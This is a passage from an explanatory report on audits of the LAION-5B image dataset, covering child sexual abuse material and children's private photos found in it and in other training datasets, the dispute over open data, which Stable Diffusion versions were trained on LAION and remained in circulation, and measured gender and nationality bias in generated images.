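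LAION's argument about dead links is also weak. LAION subtracted the 1,008 confirmed entries from 2,236 and concluded that the other 1,228 were very likely dead, since Stanford had used the same C3P information and had not found them live. But Stanford had looked at only a small part of the dataset, so some of the 1,228 could have been live links elsewhere in it. Dead links also matter to anyone asking what models were trained on, because they may have worked when developers downloaded the pictures.

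Thiel's estimate is rough. He told Hendrix that dead links alone would make the true number 30 to 50% higher than what his team could analyse, and that his "gut feeling" was two to five times what it had found. He did not say whether he was counting from the 1,008 confirmed entries or the 3,226 suspected ones. The confirmed entries would give a total of about 2,000 to 5,000, a range that includes LAION's figure of 2,236, while the suspected entries would give about 6,500 to 16,000, well above it. Even 16,000 would be fewer than three entries in a million, and Thiel agreed that the problem was not "massively bigger" than what he had detected. LAION's figure is best read as the number of exact copies of images that were on three lists.

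### Children's private photos

The clean-up also covered lawful pictures that exposed children's identities. Human Rights Watch (2024) found 170 photos of Brazilian children in LAION-5B, some of them from family blogs with few readers. Captions or web addresses often revealed a child's name, or when and where the photo was taken. In a second investigation, described in *Australia* (2024), the organisation found 190 photos of Australian children, including one from a YouTube video that its creator had kept out of search results. Each time, it had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries.

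LAION confirmed that the dataset included the photos and promised to remove them, but it disputed that models could reproduce such pictures exactly. It also urged families to take the photos off the web, because deleting a link from a dataset leaves the picture online, where other crawlers can find it. Parents can hardly follow this advice if they don't know that the dataset exists or that it links to photos of their child.

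LAION eventually removed all 399 links that Human Rights Watch had sent, although it says many of them contained nothing sensitive. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed the removal and put the number of children at 362 Australians and 358 Brazilians. Nobody has searched the remaining billions of entries for other children.

### The dispute over openness

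Both the Stanford study and the Human Rights Watch investigations depended on LAION publishing its list. This supports LAION's earlier defence of open data. Human Rights Watch similarly said that private companies' datasets "continue to go unexamined".

Thiel agreed that he could do the study only because LAION had been transparent, and he expected people to misread the study as a case against open source. He suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, and he wanted their training data open to public audit too. But he told O'Brien and Hadero that a dataset scraped from the whole web should have stayed within research, if anyone built it at all. He said it needed far more rigorous checks before release. He told 404 Media that websites should stop offering the LAION datasets for download, perhaps with copies kept for research.

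Thiel and LAION differ mainly over who should get access, and when. Vetted researchers could have done the Stanford study with restricted access, but they might not have done the 2021 audit, which outsiders began on LAION's public search page. That page is now offline, though people can still run its code themselves. After LAION withdrew the dataset, newcomers could not audit the official copy for eight months, while people who already had copies kept them.

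Openness also exposed LAION to blame, because anyone could trace the images to its dataset. A company that keeps its data secret avoids this scrutiny. Thiel noted that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had become safer in some ways, but that their makers disclosed less about the training data.

### What turned up in other datasets

LAION-5B has a larger successor, DataComp CommonPool, with 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl. Its creators released it in April 2023 and acknowledge that it overlaps heavily with LAION-5B. They filtered out sexual content and added a tool that blurs faces by default. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited the dataset for personal data and found credit card and passport numbers. They estimate that it contains at least 136,000 images of people's résumés and that the blurring tool, which users can switch off,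 misses at least 100 million real faces. The creators say they intended CommonPool for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use, as LAION's did.

NudeNet, a much smaller dataset, had a far higher rate of abuse images. It contains more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and pornographic sites, and researchers use it to build software that detects nudity. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images of minors, about one in a thousand pictures, that the Centre knows or suspects to be abusive or otherwise harmful. More than 120 showed victims whom the authorities had identified or already knew of. The dataset had been available for download since 2019, and more than 250 academic works had cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. This too is probably an undercount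 of the abuse images, because the Centre searched only for images it already knew.

For closed datasets, the public has to rely on what companies report. In 2025 Amazon sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected CSAM in data it had gathered for AI training, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon says it removed the material before training. Google and OpenAI also found and reported suspected material, though NCMEC received only a handful of such reports from companies other than Amazon. Meta said it searched its data but did not comment on the results, and Anthropic said it searched its training data and had reported nothing from it.

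Amazon's number does not show that its data was worse than LAION's. The company deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which it says produced "a high percentage of false positives", and it has not disclosed how much data it scanned. The reports also misled the public for months. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon filed 380,000 reports in the first half of 2025 under a heading for generative AI, and that newspapers and politicians thought they were about AI-generated images. All the reports came from comparing training data with hashes of known images.

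NCMEC could not act on Amazon's reports because Amazon did not say where the pictures came from. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024 (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). Every LAION-5B entry, by contrast, included a web address, so Thiel could report the sources and child protection organisations could try to get the images removed. This is a practical advantage of publishing links, apart from whether outsiders may audit the data.

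A lawsuit may give outsiders another way to examine closed data. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) reports that a survivor of child abuse sued xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, on 26 August 2026. She alleges that xAI trained its image and video generator on pictures of her abuse and that Grok then produced new ones in her likeness. Outsiders can check her claim against the training data only if the court orders xAI to disclose that data.

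## What changed for image generators trained on LAION?

Cleaning LAION-5B did not change the image generators already trained on it. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, and the finished model does not use the dataset again. LAION's later deletions therefore don't affect copies of Stable Diffusion that people downloaded in 2022. Cleaner data makes a difference only if a developer trains a new model on it and users switch to that model.

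### Which parts of LAION went into Stable Diffusion?

Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, which turns the user's prompt into numbers, and a denoising network, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. The denoising network learned what words look like from LAION's image-caption pairs. Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP as its encoder, so part of the model was trained on data that OpenAI has not released. Version 2 replaced CLIP with an OpenCLIP encoder from LAION, according to The Decoder.

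Three organisations trained the versions of Stable Diffusion below. CompVis, a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, documents the earliest ones. According to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), Runway published version 1.5 in October 2022, with computing power from Stability AI. Stability AI describes the data for version 2 in its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*.

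| Version | Trained by | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | CompVis | LAION-2B-en, then a high-resolution subset |
| 1.2 and 1.3 | CompVis | Continued from 1.1 on pictures selected for their looks |
| 1.5 | Runway | Continued from 1.2 on a similar selection, LAION-Aesthetics |
| 2 | Stability AI | Started afresh on a part of LAION-5B without most explicit images |

Google also trained its image generator Imagen on LAION-400M, along with about 460 million image-text pairs of its own, but did not release the model. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022) cites the 2021 audit of LAION-400M as one reason why Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time". Other reasons were that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes in its pictures of professions, and that people might use it for harassment and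 misinformation.

Google's decision to withhold Imagen is the clearest case of an audit influencing a developer. But Google did not repair the data, and outsiders could not examine Imagen as they could Stable Diffusion. Google's researchers acknowledged this drawback and wrote that they would look for a way to release the model that allowed outside audits without unrestricted access.

### Stricter filtering, and the model that users preferred

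For version 2, Stability AI used LAION's own NSFW classifier but set the threshold at 0.1, far stricter than the 0.5 that LAION recommended. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users that the company had to choose between a model that could draw children and one that could make pornography, Fortune (2022) reported. The company chose to exclude pornography, and many users protested. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, cite two later studies in which version 2 models still produced sexually explicit pictures despite the filter.

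Users could keep using the older model. A year after version 2 came out, the Stanford report still described a lightly filtered earlier version as the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Thiel therefore wanted action on the models as well as the dataset. He told Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download", particularly versions that lacked safeguards and were often used for abuse images. Techyes (2023) reported Stability AI's response that it had trained on only a portion of LAION-5B and had then tuned its models for safety.

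Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for eight more months. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Willner then asked the companies involved why people could still download it, and reported the answers in IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Users had downloaded the model more than six million times in the previous month, making it the most popular image generator on the platform. Stability AI stressed that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. Civitai, another site that hosts image models, said it did not know what data the model was trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse.

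Civitai's answer was weak. The company had signed Thorn's child safety principles that spring. The published model card for version 1.5 named LAION's data, and Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported in June 2023 that offenders were using the model to make abuse images.

On 29 August 2024, the day before LAION released Re-LAION-5B, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Harris and Willner thought their questions had prompted the removal. Runway called it a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained. The timing suggests the questions at least hastened the decision, but Runway did not confirm this.

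The removal had little practical effect, because the licence and the file were already in circulation. Volunteers put a copy on Hugging Face within about ten days, and in November 2025 the site listed 2.36 million downloads of that copy. Other copies were online in the summer of 2026, including one that Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes as a mirror of the deleted original. Developers also continue to build on the model. Hugging Face's *DiffusionLAIR SD1.5*, online in September 2026, is a version tuned to produce pictures that people prefer. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was also trained on LAION-5B, was in Microsoft's catalogue in March 2026.

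Something similar happened when Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models made to imitate real people. Users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A platform can make a model harder to find, which may deter casual users, but it cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

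### Why can these models produce abuse images?

Thorn gives two possible explanations for how a model can generate child abuse images. Its training data may have included enough of them for it to produce similar ones. Or it may combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children, much as it can draw an astronaut on a horse without having been trained on such a picture.

There is little evidence for Harris and Willner's unqualified claim that models can make this material "because they've seen examples before". Known abuse images were a tiny fraction of LAION-5B, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on only parts of the dataset. The Stanford researchers said that such images do not necessarily influence what a model produces. They worried more about repeated copies of the same picture, which could reinforce the likeness of a particular victim. Thorn points to research in which diffusion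 models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, memorised individual training images. The abuse images may therefore matter more for the children in them than for the model's general abilities.

There is better evidence that image generators can produce abuse images by combining concepts they learned separately. Creţu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that generators can combine concepts in this way, and they conclude that removing abuse images alone is not enough. Thorn found that the models most popular with offenders were descendants of version 1.5 with further training on adult pornography, which fits this explanation. But some offenders had also trained models on abuse images, so usage patterns don't show whether the ability came from combining concepts or from training on abuse images. No researcher could lawfully run a direct test, which would compare a model trained with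 abuse images to one trained without them.

If models learn to produce abuse images from examples in the training data, developers should remove those examples, as LAION did for Re-LAION-5B. If models combine what they learn separately about children and sexual content, developers also have to keep one or the other out of the training data. In that case, the "research-safe" version of Re-LAION-5B offers considerably more protection than the "research" version, because it lacks most of the pornography.

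Creţu and colleagues tested removing pictures of children from training data, which Thorn recommends for datasets that contain adult sexual content. They compared more than 20 automatic detectors. The best recognised 94% of the pictures of children, so it would miss millions in a dataset of billions. They then trained image generators on filtered data and tested them with a harmless stand-in for abuse material, a child wearing glasses. They concluded that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open ones, whose users can alter the weights. Filtering also made the models worse at drawing playgrounds and less likely to show young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother".

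Glasses are common and easy to draw, so there is some doubt about how far a result from this stand-in applies to abuse images. Still, the finding about open models is consistent with Thorn's judgement that better data for version 1.5 would have had limited effect unless the hobbyists who trained it further had been equally careful. Thorn wants developers to remove abuse images regardless, because training on a record of a child's abuse harms that child again, whatever the model then draws.

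### Does bias in the data reach the pictures?

The audits by Birhane and colleagues tested CLIP models, not image generators. Other researchers have compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with its training data, mostly for gender. An early comparison, *Fair Diffusion* (2023), found that the gender balance of generated coaches was about the same as in LAION-5B, but the balance of generated firefighters was different.

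Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked whether the model exaggerates the bias in its data. They took 62 occupations, generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts, and compared these with LAION images whose captions named the occupation. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training images, the amplification is:

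$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

For engineers, *T* was 25 and *G* was 10, so *G* was 15 points further from an even split than *T*. The average increase across all occupations was 12.57 points for version 1.4.

Most of this came from the way people write captions. They tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics specified gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The test prompts never mentioned gender. Among the engineers in LAION whose captions also left it out, only 10% were women, the same share as in the model's images. When the researchers compared prompts only with similarly worded captions that did not state gender, the average fell to 4.35 points. When they used the captions as prompts, it fell to 0.68 points.

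That last figure makes the model look better than it is, because many of the captions specified the gender. For captions that did not, the average was 2.05 points. Stable Diffusion thus seems to reproduce the gender bias in LAION with little exaggeration, which makes the composition of the dataset more important.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* extends the comparison to thousands of words. The researchers calculated how often LAION-400M images with each word in the caption showed women rather than men, and generated 100 pictures per word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. Using a linear fit, the gender balance in the dataset predicted 64% of the variation between words in the gender balance of version 1.1's pictures, and 63% for version 1.4. The relationship is strong, but it does not establish that LAION was the cause. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, which the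 researchers assumed to be similar to LAION-400M, and the OpenAI text encoder they used had probably learned many of the same associations from the web.

The study found a marked racial skew in the data. Among images with crime-related words in their captions, the share of people whom the classifier labelled Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the whole dataset. The share labelled Black was 51% higher, and the share labelled White was 22% lower. The classifier assigned these labels by appearance, and even two human annotators agreed only moderately on them. It is still unclear whether the skew carries over to models. The researchers' test for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White.

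Boddeti's group has looked at newer generators. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, generated 2,000 pictures per nationality with Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, an open model from Black Forest Labs. Their stereotype score counts only exaggeration in the direction of the stereotype:

$$\Psi=\max(0,\;P_{\text{pictures}}-P_{\text{reality}})$$

If 27.3% of the pictures of Iranians show a turban and 0.2% of Iranians wear one, the score is 27.1 points. The table gives the share of pictures with each attribute.

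| Attribute | Assumed real rate | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian with turban | 0.2% | 27.3% | 69.0% | 38.2% |
| Iranian shown as a man | 50% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 83.6% |
| Mexican with moustache | 25% | 77.8% | 34.1% | 84.7% |
| Mexican with sombrero | 50% | 56.6% | 17.6% | 58.6% |

Over all 15 attributes in the study, the average score is about 29 points for Stable Diffusion 2 and 24 for each of the newer models. That is a modest improvement, and for Iranians Stable Diffusion 3 was worse than its predecessor. Some of the scores are also too low. Stable Diffusion 3 showed 17.6% of Mexicans in sombreros, which scored zero because the baseline assumes that half of all Mexicans wear them. With a realistic baseline, the 17.6% would count as a stereotype.

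Dehdashtian and colleagues used an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B to recognise the attributes, so the model may share the biases they wanted to measure. They also found higher scores for countries with fewer internet users, but they compared only three countries. They did not trace the stereotypes to particular training data, so when Stable Diffusion 3 drew more female doctors than version 2, they could only hypothesise that its developers had balanced the data.

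### Disclosure and law

Stability AI's model card for Stable Diffusion 2 names the dataset, the filter and the threshold, so outsiders could largely reconstruct its training data. Researchers still depend on that generation of models. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, for example, relied on it in 2025.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models, which can include large image generators, to publish a summary of their training content. A summary can show that a developer used LAION, but nobody can use it to check individual images against a hash list the way Thiel did.

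Laws on abuse images mostly concern the images themselves. Creţu and colleagues note that many countries criminalise photorealistic AI images that reproduce the likeness of real children, while laws on fictional depictions vary. Thorn's principles for developers are voluntary, and in 2024 Thorn wrote that nobody faced legal liability for ignoring them. Harris and Willner suggested a law against providing AI systems that can produce abuse images. If models can produce them by combining concepts, that law would apply to almost any open model that has learned to draw both children and sexual content, not only those trained on LAION-5B.
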